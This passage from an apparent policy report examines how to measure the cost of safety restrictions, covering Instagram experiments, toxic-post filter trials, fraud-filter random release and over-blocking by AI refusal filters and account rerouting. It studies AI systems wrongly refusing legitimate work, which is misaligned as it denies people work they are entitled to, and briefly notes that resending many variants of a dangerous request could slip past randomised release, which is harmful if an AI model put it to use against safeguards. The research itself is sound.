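The choice of metric can matter as much as the margin. In 2020, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, and internal research found that this reduced how often people compared their likes with others'. Time spent fell by 0.29% and advertising revenue by 1%, according to the districts' lawyers. A margin of 0.5% would allow the estimated loss of time but not the estimated loss of revenue. Meta made hidden likes optional in 2021 instead of turning them on for everyone. The company has long said the research was inconclusive, but the settlement now requires it to hide likes for teenagers by default.

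Growth teams have a good reason to resist small losses in usage, because they add up. Ten changes that each reduce usage by 0.5% reduce it by about 4.9% in total. A company could limit the total by deciding once a year how much usage it is willing to lose for safety, and letting the safety team choose which changes to make within that limit. The team could then propose one change that reduces usage by 2% and does a lot of good, which a limit of 0.5% on each change would rule out.

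Competition also affects how large a margin a company can keep. If teenagers leave Instagram for an app with fewer protections, Instagram loses users and the teenagers may be no safer. Under the settlement, Meta's two-hour limit lasts five years, or ten if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions. An industry-wide rule would reduce each company's loss but leave users with fewer alternatives if the rule is bad. Greene (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the settlement harms users of all ages.

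### Safety as the guardrail

A company could instead make usage the goal and safety the guardrail. A team that wanted to recommend more accounts to teenagers would then have to show that unwanted contact didn't rise by more than a set margin. In a 2021 survey by Meta, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances there in the past week. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point would require survey answers from about 72,000 teenagers in each group. Instagram is large enough to do this for major changes, though probably not for every small one. Rarer harms would need far larger samples.

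Meta already had limits of this kind for changes to the algorithm that ranks posts. The districts' lawyers cite a technical document that allowed such a change to worsen safety by up to 0.1% for users in general and 0.24% for teenagers. They call this shocking, but the higher limit for teenagers may have a statistical reason. Estimates are less precise for smaller groups, and the confidence interval for a group with 17% of all users is about 2.4 times as wide as the interval for everyone, which matches the ratio between the two limits. According to another document in the case, teenagers make up 18% of daily users. Meta may therefore have set each limit at the smallest change its tests could reliably detect, which would still leave teenagers with less protection than adults.

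These allowances add up too. If 100 ranking changes each used their full allowance, the safety measure would be about 27% worse for teenagers and 10.5% worse for users in general. To catch this, the company could keep a small random group on the old ranking for a year and compare everyone else with that group, but it would have to end the comparison early if the old ranking proved much more dangerous.

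A safety guardrail also does nothing to reduce existing harm. Private accounts would have failed under this system because the goal was usage, which they were expected to lower. A change designed to protect people needs safety as its success metric, with a limit on how much it may burden them. When a change is designed to increase usage, usage should be the metric and safety the limit. A company that always makes usage the goal can prevent new features from making Instagram more dangerous, but it will never approve a protection that lowers usage.

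## Independent trials of filters for toxic posts

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's internal experiments comes from leaks and lawsuits. Academic researchers have run trials on the same platforms without the companies' help, by changing what volunteers see in their browsers. Some of these trials measured both how much the volunteers used the platforms and whether they were better or worse off.

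### How a browser extension replaces the company

A browser extension is a program that can alter web pages on the user's own computer. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, describes how an extension can capture a social media feed, change it and put it back on the page. To filter toxic posts, the extension sends each post to a classifier that predicts what share of people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. If the predicted share is above a threshold, the extension removes the post and the next one moves up.

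Everyone in the trial installs the extension, but it filters posts only for a randomly chosen group. The platform's ranking algorithm receives no direct information about what the extension hides, so it is unlikely to compensate by serving different posts.

An extension can also record visits to other websites, which a company's own A/B test can't do.

### Lost usage

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from summer 2022 with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter ads. A browser extension recorded their normal use for two weeks, then filtered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them for six weeks. It hid 6.6% of the posts and comments the platforms tried to show them.

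| Measure | Change per day | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes | −6.8% |
| Time on Twitter | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −1.5% |
| Ads on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Ads on Twitter | −0.6 (not significant at the 5% level) | −5.7% |
| Time on 38 related sites without the filter | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

Exposure to ads on Facebook fell much more than time spent there, probably because Facebook places ads between posts in the feed, and people scrolled through about 25% fewer posts.

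The filtered group spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms and 1.8 more on the other sites. By these estimates, about four fifths of the lost time moved to those other sites, although the margins of error are wide. Facebook would record a clear drop in usage, even though many of these users were reading a different site instead.

The researchers combined time, ads, clicks and other measures into one index of engagement. The index fell significantly across all three platforms, but the fall was significant only at the 10% level once they allowed for similarities between the same person's days. The fall on Facebook alone was still significant at the 5% level.

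### Reordering posts instead of hiding them

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. The algorithms changed the feeds on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. Only one resembles a restriction on toxic posts, because it moved them down the feed and moved constructive posts up.

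| Algorithm | Facebook (minutes a day) | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Replace some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties might value | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add news from reliable sources | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
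| Published estimate for all five together | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

People in the trial averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so some of these changes are fairly large in percentage terms.

The last row is almost identical to the published estimate for the first two algorithms combined. A simple average of all five would be −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12. The other three algorithms started about a month later, and the analysis mainly compares people with others on the same schedule, so the combined estimate may contain little information about those three.

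The algorithm that moved toxic posts down reduced total time on the three platforms by an estimated 0.06 minutes a day, with a 95% interval from about a 4% loss to a 3% gain. According to the paper's subtitle, the approach reduces polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". But a company that would accept a loss of at most 0.5% couldn't approve the algorithm on this evidence, because the interval includes larger losses.

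In the trial, the algorithm that challenged stereotypes increased time on X, but people who had it reported slightly worse experiences across the three platforms.

### Effects on mental health

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts made users feel worse. In a six-week trial on Facebook, X and Reddit, their extension hid posts that at least a third of people would probably call toxic. Toxic posts made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw.

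Participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before and after. Symptoms in the filtered group worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. The change amounted to 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale.

Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect on symptoms was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic and depend less on personal ties. The researchers suggest that the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. They recommend that platforms consider labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to read them.

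The researchers registered the trial's main hypothesis in advance. For half of the control group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. This had no detectable effect on mental health, so hiding posts alone probably didn't cause the harm. Symptoms were still elevated in a follow-up survey at 12 weeks.

The size of the effect is open to doubt, though. Of 1,394 people who enrolled, the main analysis includes only the 664 who used the extension and completed the six-week survey. Dropout was similar in both groups, which makes the comparison fairer, but the people who left might have reacted differently. The 12-percentage-point rise in the share of people with at least moderate symptoms is also larger than the roughly five points expected if scores followed a bell curve and everyone's symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations.

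Other trials haven't found the same harm. The 2022 trial found no significant effect on well-being, but only 384 people answered its final survey, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.15. Stray and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their algorithm for moving toxic posts down had almost no effect on well-being and the interval excluded changes larger than about 0.06 standard deviations in either direction. Moving a post down is milder than removing it, and they used a different questionnaire, so their result and the Warwick estimate could both be right. Hiding toxic posts may well make some people lonelier or more anxious, but the average harm is probably smaller than the Warwick estimate.

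The Warwick researchers also converted the harm into money. They used quality-adjusted life-years, which count time in poor health as worth less than time in good health, and valued the loss at participants' own incomes. They estimated a loss of about $158 per filtered person. The Facebook ads that each filtered person stopped seeing in the 2022 trial were worth about 65 cents over six weeks at that year's prices. Even if $158 is ten times too high, lost advertising would be a very poor measure of lost welfare.

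### What people would accept to give something up

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether engagement reflects welfare. Some participants saw a racist post, and others saw a nearly identical harmless one. The racist post made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But it also raised their willingness to accept, the smallest payment they would take to transcribe 100 similar posts, by $0.62, which suggests they liked the posts less. The difference in payment was no longer significant when the researchers left out people from a pilot study, so this is only suggestive evidence that people click more on posts they would rather avoid.

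*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to Facebook as a whole. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the researchers asked 2,743 users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer had already drawn an offer at random. If the offer was higher than the user's amount, the user received the full offer and had to deactivate. Otherwise, the user kept Facebook and received no payment.

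Under this rule, people do best by answering truthfully. Suppose the least someone would accept to leave Facebook is $60. Saying $90 wouldn't increase the payment, because the computer has already set the offer, but it would make them miss an offer of $75 that they would have liked. Saying $40 could force them to leave for $50, which is less than Facebook is worth to them.

The median amount people asked for to leave Facebook was $100, and the mean was $180. Nearly everyone was randomly offered either $102 or nothing, so among the 61% who asked for less than $102, leaving was effectively random. Those who left gained about an hour a day. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% of them agreed that the break had been good for them.

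People therefore wanted a substantial payment to give up Facebook, even though it was making them slightly less happy on average. One explanation is that they misjudged how they would feel without it. After four weeks away, they wanted up to 14% less money to stay off for another four weeks than they otherwise would have. But this explains only part of the mismatch, because they still wanted most of the money after a month without Facebook.

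Users may also have wanted things from Facebook that a well-being survey doesn't measure. For example, the people who left knew less about recent news. Someone could reasonably accept being a little more anxious to follow politics or hear about a cousin's wedding. The mean of $180 also includes users who wanted far more than $102, while the well-being result excludes them because the researchers never paid them to leave.

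Neither willingness to accept nor well-being is clearly the right measure for judging a restriction. Willingness to accept works best when people understand what they are losing. Participants who had the filter in the Warwick trial were no more likely than the others to report a change in their social media experience, so they could hardly have put a price on its effects. By contrast, a penetration tester whose AI assistant refuses to write an exploit knows what was lost and can estimate the cost of the extra work. A question about well-being might not detect that loss at all, because the tester could be just as happy while earning less.

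### When other people's restrictions matter

The trials filtered posts for a few people scattered among millions of users. If a platform filtered posts for everyone, the effect on each person could differ, because people also react to what others write. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on which version other people get.

In the 2022 trial, users with the filter wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Their friends would have seen those milder posts. If everyone had the filter, people would probably write fewer toxic posts, but the trial couldn't measure that benefit.

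Interference can also increase the loss of usage. Suppose a filter makes one person spend 9% less time on Facebook when nobody else has it, and that people spend 3% less time there for every 10% fall in their friends' activity, because there is less to read. If everyone gets the filter, the total percentage fall in time spent, *x*, satisfies *x* = 9 + 0.3*x*, so *x* is about 13%.

The effect on loneliness could be the opposite if everyone used the filter. Someone who uses it alone may miss an argument their friends are discussing, but if nobody sees the post, the friends may talk about something else and nobody is left out. Similarly, a person who wants $100 to quit Facebook on their own might want much less if their friends were quitting too. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results apply mainly to individuals making their own choice.

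Interference between users often matters little for an AI assistant. If a nurse asks about a lab result in a private chat and gets a refusal, the refusal hardly affects a novelist using the same product. In such cases, assigning users to versions individually should give nearly the right answer.

Spillover between users matters more in shared workspaces. If a filter stops one programmer's agent from repairing a server, a colleague without the filter may do the repair. The first programmer still gets a working server, so the trial would record little loss, even though the repair would be harder if the whole team had the filter. The company could avoid this problem by assigning whole teams, rather than individuals, to have the filter or not, as in the proposed test of auto mode.

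A filter's effect on published work is harder to measure. If a filter prevents a security researcher from finishing a free tool that thousands of companies would have used, companies in both groups lose the tool, so comparing the groups shows no difference. To detect that loss, someone would have to count the useful tools researchers in each group publish and estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to everyone else.

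### Applying the design to AI chat products

Researchers already use extensions to test AI tools. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes one that adds AI-written feedback drafts to Gradescope, a grading website, in only one of two conditions. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants installed an AI assistant for Reddit and got one of four versions at random.

A similar extension could test an additional filter on a chat product such as ChatGPT. It would hold back each answer while a classifier checked it. For a random half of volunteers, it would replace any answer the classifier flagged with a refusal. The other half would wait just as long but see every answer, so that delays wouldn't distort the comparison. The extension could also record whether people took a blocked question to another assistant, and researchers could later ask them whether they had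 solved their problem.

The biggest limitation is that an extension can't remove a product's existing restrictions. It can hide a post that is already on the page, but it can't reveal an answer that a model refused to write. When a model refuses a harmless question, researchers could send the question to a different model and show that model's answer to half of the volunteers. This would measure the value of the second model's answers, which may be quite different from the value of the original model's unrestricted answers.

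Researchers could also work with a small company. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports an experiment with 282 users of a travel-planning startup's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's models and was given different instructions about its tone. A company like this could test its own restrictions, including in a phone app, but it couldn't switch off refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.

Sample size is also a problem. The toxicity filter hid about one item in 15, so it affected nearly every regular user. Anthropic's weapons filter rarely blocks anything, and in the earlier example, detecting a 10-point fall in retention from a block that rare took 80,000 users in total. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 to get 9,386 participants, or about $43 each. At that price, 80,000 would cost about $3.4 million. Recruiting biologists or security professionals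 would be more practical, because they are much more likely to encounter the filter.

People who do sensitive work may be especially reluctant to volunteer. A hospital or bank is unlikely to let its staff install an extension that reads every conversation with an AI assistant. If the trial included only people with less sensitive work, it could miss the blocks that harm users most.

Browser extensions also usually work only on desktop computers. In the 2022 trial, users with the filter also posted less from their phones, so they didn't seem to be using phones to get around it. But the filter left few visible traces, whereas a chatbot user who sees a refusal on a laptop could type the same question into a phone within seconds. The researchers would then wrongly record the question as unanswered.

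Visible refusals could also make dropout harder to handle. In the ranking trial, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, but in a trial of AI refusals, people could escape the added filter by uninstalling the extension. The most frustrated users would probably leave the filtered group first, and researchers would have to follow up with them.

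## Blocked card payments and the search for mistaken blocks

A browser extension can't recover an answer that a company's filter has blocked, so outside researchers can't use one to find out which blocks were mistakes. Payment companies have a similar problem. When a fraud filter refuses a card payment, the sale doesn't happen, so nobody learns whether the customer was honest. This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

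### How refused payments disappear from the data

Suppose a thief buys a television with a stolen card number. The cardholder notices and disputes the charge, and the shop has to return the money. The dispute shows that the payment was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payments company Stripe, reports that a company may have to wait about 60 days for most disputes to arrive. A refused payment never produces a dispute or a completed sale.

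Around one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.1% of honest payments therefore refuses about as many honest payments as there are fraudulent ones.

Suppose Stripe scores each payment from 0 to 100 for risk and blocks everything above 50. A shop complains that the filter is blocking payments from its regular customers, and Stripe considers raising the threshold to 70. It can't tell how much fraud this would let in, because it has blocked every payment that scored between 50 and 70.

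Retraining the filter is difficult for the same reason. Manapat described a company that trains a fraud model, uses it for a year, then trains another in exactly the same way on newer data. The new model is much worse. Manapat attributed most of the decline to the old model, which had blocked much of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from, though people often blame fraudsters for changing their methods.

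Testing a filter only on the cases it accepted can also mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants distorted estimates of their accuracy for all applicants.

The missing outcomes also tend to be the ones that hurt people other than the decision-maker. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a bad loan hurts the lender, which can see the default in its records. Refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant, and the lender never sees that mistake. An AI developer has a similar incentive to worry more about a dangerous answer that makes the news than about a chemist who gave up after a question was blocked.

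### Releasing a random sample

Manapat's remedy is to let a small random share of the flagged payments through and check which ones turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 payments and the company releases 5% of them, or 500. Two months later, 300 have turned out to be legitimate and 200 fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 300 × 20 = 6,000 of the flagged payments were legitimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5,600 to 6,400.

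The company can limit its losses by releasing fewer of the riskiest payments. If *p* is the chance that it releases a given payment, then

estimated honest payments among those flagged = sum of 1/*p* over the released payments that prove honest.

Suppose 6,000 of the flagged payments are borderline and 4,000 are very risky. The company could release 500 payments by releasing 5% of each group, or by releasing 8% of the borderline payments and 0.5% of the very risky ones.

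| Group | Flagged | Honest | Frauds released at 5% for both | Frauds released at 8% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 6,000 | 5,400 | 30 | 48 |
| Very risky | 4,000 | 600 | 170 | 17 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 200 | 65 |

If the average fraud costs $100, the uneven plan cuts the loss from $20,000 to $6,500. Manapat suggested treating the loss as a budget, such as $10,000 a month that the risk team agrees to lose to evaluate the filter.

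The weights are essential in the uneven plan. Of the 500 released payments, 435 would be honest, so an analyst who ignored the weights would conclude that 87% of blocks were mistakes, when the true figure is 60%. Weighting gives 432 × 12.5 + 3 × 200 = 6,000 mistaken blocks.

But this estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 650 payments instead of about 430. If four of the 20 very risky payments had proved honest instead of three, the total would have risen by 200. Manapat reported that Stripe's own estimates fluctuated for this reason. If a company releases one in 10,000 of its riskiest payments, each released payment counts as 10,000 and can dominate three months of data.

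The company also has to decide what counts as one case. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent. Manapat recommended releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

Random release lets the company use its records of the released payments to estimate how any number of other thresholds or models would have performed, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that users get.

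### Strict and lenient judges

Courts have the same gap in their records, but they can't easily release defendants at random. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions, where a judge can learn whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them. They made use of differences in leniency between judges. If cases are assigned more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

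Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 fail to return to court. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100, and 12 fail to return. To test an algorithm, researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and remove the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest. If 9 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number. This method, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, doesn't require guessing what any detained person would have done.

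The lenient judge released 72 people who returned to court, and the strict judge released 58. Since their defendants were similar, the strict judge must have mistakenly detained about 14 more people who would have returned than the lenient judge did. We don't know how many such people either judge detained in total.

D'Amour explains a more general result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which is that if a randomised trial compares two ways of making decisions, researchers can calculate the difference in their errors even though many outcomes are missing. A system that nobody has used yet is harder to assess. If a proposed fraud filter would allow 2,000 payments that the current one blocks, anywhere from none to all of them might be honest, and the company can narrow that range only by letting some of them through.

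An AI classifier usually applies the same threshold to everyone, so its decisions don't naturally vary in strictness. The developer would have to create that variation by randomly assigning users different thresholds.

### Which AI requests could be released at random

A fraudulent payment costs at most the amount charged plus some fees, and a dispute usually reveals it within a few months. A dangerous answer from an AI model could contribute to many deaths, and the developer might never hear about it. If a company answered 500 blocked questions about toxins and no attack followed, it would learn almost nothing about how many of the users had bad intentions.

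So an AI developer can learn less from random release than Stripe does. The developer could still measure how much a block hurts users, for example by comparing how many finish their work or come back the following week with and without the block. But someone would have to read the requests to judge which were harmless.

Attackers can also exploit randomness. If each flagged request has a separate 5% chance of release, someone who sends 45 versions of the same dangerous question has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The developer should therefore randomise by account instead of by request, although an attacker can open more accounts.

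Whether a release is defensible depends mostly on the worst outcome it could plausibly cause. Suppose one in 10,000 flagged requests is dangerous. Releasing 500 then carries about a 5% chance of answering at least one dangerous request. That risk may be acceptable if the danger is a slightly better phishing email, but not if it is a working method for making a virus spread more easily.

Good candidates for release include school biology questions, routine debugging and other requests inside Fable 5's safety margin. A developer could also release requests that weaker public models answer equally well, since blocking those gives little protection. It could first have a person or a slower, more accurate classifier check each request, then release a random sample of those that pass.

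Requests for working exploits against hospital software or for help with dangerous pathogens should stay blocked, even though some come from professionals with good reasons. These professionals may lose the most from a filter, but the developer can't safely measure their loss by letting through a random sample of blocked requests, so it has to rely on weaker evidence.

### Expert review of blocked requests

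The most direct substitute is to have experts read a sample of blocked requests. Reading the requests doesn't release them, so the developer can include as many of the riskiest ones as it likes. Insurers do something similar when deciding which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more likely to be fraudulent. A developer that samples blocked requests this way can correct for the uneven sampling with the same 1/*p* weights.

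Expert reviewers can recognise a harmless exam question, but like a classifier, they often can't tell who is asking or why. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even "find vulnerabilities in my code" is ambiguous. Forcing reviewers to choose between harmless and dangerous would hide this uncertainty. If they label 350 of 500 blocked requests as harmless, 50 as dangerous and 100 as unclear, the developer should report that between 70% and 90% of the blocks were mistakes.

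Doctors face a similar problem when a treatment decision prevents anyone from observing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates these patients from those with known outcomes and evaluates predictions about them against experts' guesses, which it calls "imperfect but clinically meaningful". The same separation would suit blocked AI requests. Two experts could independently label each unclear request, which would at least show how often they disagree.

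Expert review misses people who have stopped asking questions that get blocked. It can also miss customers whose data the developer doesn't keep or can't inspect. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Reviewers see only the request, so they can't tell whether the block delayed the user by ten seconds or a week.

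### OpenAI's rerouted Codex accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which could affect a whole account. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said in the system card that this was a precaution because it couldn't be certain the model had reached that level.

OpenAI said it expected the restrictions to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it did not say how many accounts it had rerouted or how many users it had wrongly flagged.

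Some users complained, including one in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* who accused OpenAI of taking access away because of "false triggers about cybersecurity". Like the complaints about Fable 5, these don't show how common mistakes were.

A mistake affects more requests when a restriction applies to a whole account. Suppose a developer sends 100 requests a week and one of them looks suspicious. Rerouting just that request by mistake affects one answer, while rerouting the account for a week affects 100. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for businesses that use some of its newer models through the API, warns that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for an entire organisation if it doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier. At an organisation with 50 developers who each send 100 requests a week, one mistaken week-long suspension would block 5,000 requests.

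Account-level checks can use a pattern of requests, which is often more revealing than a single one, and they stop an attacker from simply rewording a blocked question. OpenAI says it uses human review and warnings before revoking an individual user's access. But in this example, a week-long account restriction would affect fewer legitimate requests than a request-level filter only if it made fewer than one hundredth as many mistakes. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

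The loss per request also depends on how much worse GPT-5.2 is, and the system card gives conflicting evidence about security work. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 47% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. But the outside testing company Irregular found that GPT-5.2 did better on network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and equally well at evading detection. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so its comparison isn't entirely fair. If GPT-5.2 is as good at hacking, rerouting requests to it does little harm to security researchers' work on such tasks, but also little to stop attackers.

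### Appeals and feedback buttons

OpenAI asked Codex users to report mistakes with a feedback command. It can use these reports to find and fix particular faults, but they are a poor way to count mistakes because people report only what they notice, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. At first, users got a notice that they had been rerouted only in an early test version of Codex's command-line program. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer describes noticing that Codex had become slower and felt different, then finding the older model's name in its logs.

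Suppose OpenAI's filter wrongly reroutes 1,000 people, 300 of them notice, and a third of those complain. OpenAI gets 100 complaints. If it then adds a clear message about the rerouting, 900 people might notice. If a third of them complain, OpenAI gets 300 complaints, even though the filter hasn't changed. A manager who judged the filter by complaints would therefore have a reason to keep the message obscure.

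Formal appeals have similar gaps. Businesses that use OpenAI's API can contact support if they need their access back before a seven-day restriction ends. Many would probably wait, especially if they have another supplier. Those that do appeal probably have the most to lose or the most patience, and they may include some attackers. Even if OpenAI granted 80% of appeals, the share of all its restrictions that were mistakes could be higher or lower.

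A developer could correct for much of this by also reviewing a random sample of restricted users who didn't appeal. If 80% of appeals succeed but only 30% of the sampled restrictions prove mistaken, the success rate of appeals greatly overstates the error rate. It could instead understate the error rate if honest users usually give up rather than appeal.

### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both let some security professionals prove who they are to get fewer blocks. OpenAI's programme began with an identity check for individuals and a separate route for companies. Anthropic's current programme has three tiers, and applicants must describe their work and meet security requirements.

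These programmes could also help developers measure how often their filters block legitimate requests. Anthropic could run its ordinary filter on verified users' traffic as a shadow deployment, recording what the filter would have blocked without blocking it. No unverified person would get a dangerous answer as a result. If verified testers sent 200,000 legitimate requests and the filter would have stopped 60,000, its false positive rate for that work would be 30%.

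That rate might not apply to other security staff, since people with wider access probably attempt riskier work. As with auto mode, comparing users' output before and after they get access would also be unreliable, because people may apply when their work changes. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. If it can't admit all suitable applicants at once, it could admit them in random order and compare those who get access first with those still waiting. The comparison would work best if the wait were long enough for people to do a substantial piece of work.

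The programmes leave out many of the people filters affect. Individuals can join only Anthropic's lowest tier, and only with a paid plan. Anthropic may turn down organisations if it can't confirm who they are, if it has concerns about their legal environment, or if they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It isn't yet accepting applications to build the extra capabilities into products that customers use directly. A small security company may therefore be able to use them on its own code but not in the scanner it sells.

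Other people are eligible but don't want to apply. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a customer who said they paid $2,400 a year objected to providing a government ID and a selfie video. A programmer whose ordinary debugging gets blocked once a month may not think it worth applying. Someone dealing with an attack on their company's network can't wait seven days.

A programme for biologists would probably have similar gaps. A large university can vouch for its virologists, but a student or a retired scientist working alone may have nobody to do so. A developer that measured false positives only among verified biologists would know little about how often it wrongly blocks these people, or nurses and teachers who ask biology questions.

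### The ethics of an unprotected group

An AI developer can't refund the victims of a cyberattack the way a payments company can refund a shop after letting a fraudulent payment through to test its filter. The developer therefore needs a stronger justification for giving anyone an unfiltered product, and users' consent isn't enough.

Consent works best when the user bears the risk. A programmer can reasonably let an AI agent delete files in their own test project without asking first, but can't consent on behalf of customers whose records the agent might erase. Asking for volunteers could also make an experiment more dangerous, because attackers would be especially keen to join a group with the filters turned off. Verified professionals are safer volunteers, but they aren't typical users.

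Outsiders face the least extra risk when the developer was already planning to change the filter. If the developer gives a new filter to a random half of users first, the other half temporarily keep the protection they already had. Delaying their switch by two weeks might be reasonable for a spam filter, but it would be much harder to justify if the new filter fixed a serious weakness that attackers were already using.

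The developer should set a stopping rule in advance, based on something it can observe quickly. A payments company that waits for disputes may learn two months too late that it has exceeded its budget, so it should also limit how many payments it releases each day. An AI developer that plans to stop after the first confirmed attack may never learn that one has happened. It could instead have reviewers read the released requests every day and stop as soon as they find one that should not have been answered.

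That still wouldn't undo the answer, so for the most dangerous subjects, the check has to come before the release. An independent reviewer should also be able to stop the test, because the product team has an interest in finishing it.

Refusing to run any test also has a downside. In the payments example, the filter turned away about 6,000 honest customers, and the company would have had no good estimate of that number without the random releases. When a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, it seems more responsible to release a few cases than to keep blocking thousands of people without checking. For help with weapons, even a very small random release is too dangerous, and developers should accept a less certain estimate of how much the filter harms legitimate users.

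## What usage data can say about the alignment tax

An experiment on a live product can show how much worse a restriction makes the product for users. Debates about AI policy usually concern the whole alignment tax, which also includes the money and time a developer spends making a system safe.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that making an advanced AI safe takes extra code and testing, so a careful project will be slower than a reckless one. A copy of the page on the Alignment Forum gives the difference as at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. According to the EA Forum, Christiano sees two ways to respond, which are to get developers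 to pay the tax or to reduce it.

By January 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had divided the alignment tax into three parts in the blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Performance taxes are abilities that an aligned model loses compared with an unaligned one. Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters that alignment requires. Time-to-deployment taxes are the time a developer takes to align a model it has already trained.

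Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike published his estimate, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

Leike also suggests expressing lost performance as extra computing. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike calculates a tax of 40%, although three extra answers on a tenth of tasks add only 30%. This measure puts different losses on one scale, but it works only if trying again helps, which it doesn't when a filter always blocks a chemist's question.

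### What a deployment experiment can measure

An A/B test can measure part of the performance tax but not the development tax, because the developer has paid for the filter whichever version a user gets. The development tax has to be calculated from the company's accounts.

An A/B test normally can't measure delay either, because both groups waited for the same launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) because of cybersecurity risk. Until Z.ai published the weights, no outside group had them, so there was no one to compare with the users who went without.

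To study the effects of delay, a developer could give a random sample of users a finished model two weeks early and compare how much work they and the other users complete in that time. This would help estimate what two weeks of access are worth to users, but not what the company loses if a rival launches first.

Even for performance, an A/B test usually makes a narrower comparison than Leike's. If a company turns off one filter for half of its users, those users still get a model trained to refuse some requests, so the test measures only that filter's effect on performance, not the effect of alignment as a whole.

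### Measuring the tax without users

Researchers often measure the performance tax by giving a model the same tests before and after alignment training. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests. Mixing some of the original training text back into the training recovered most of the loss.

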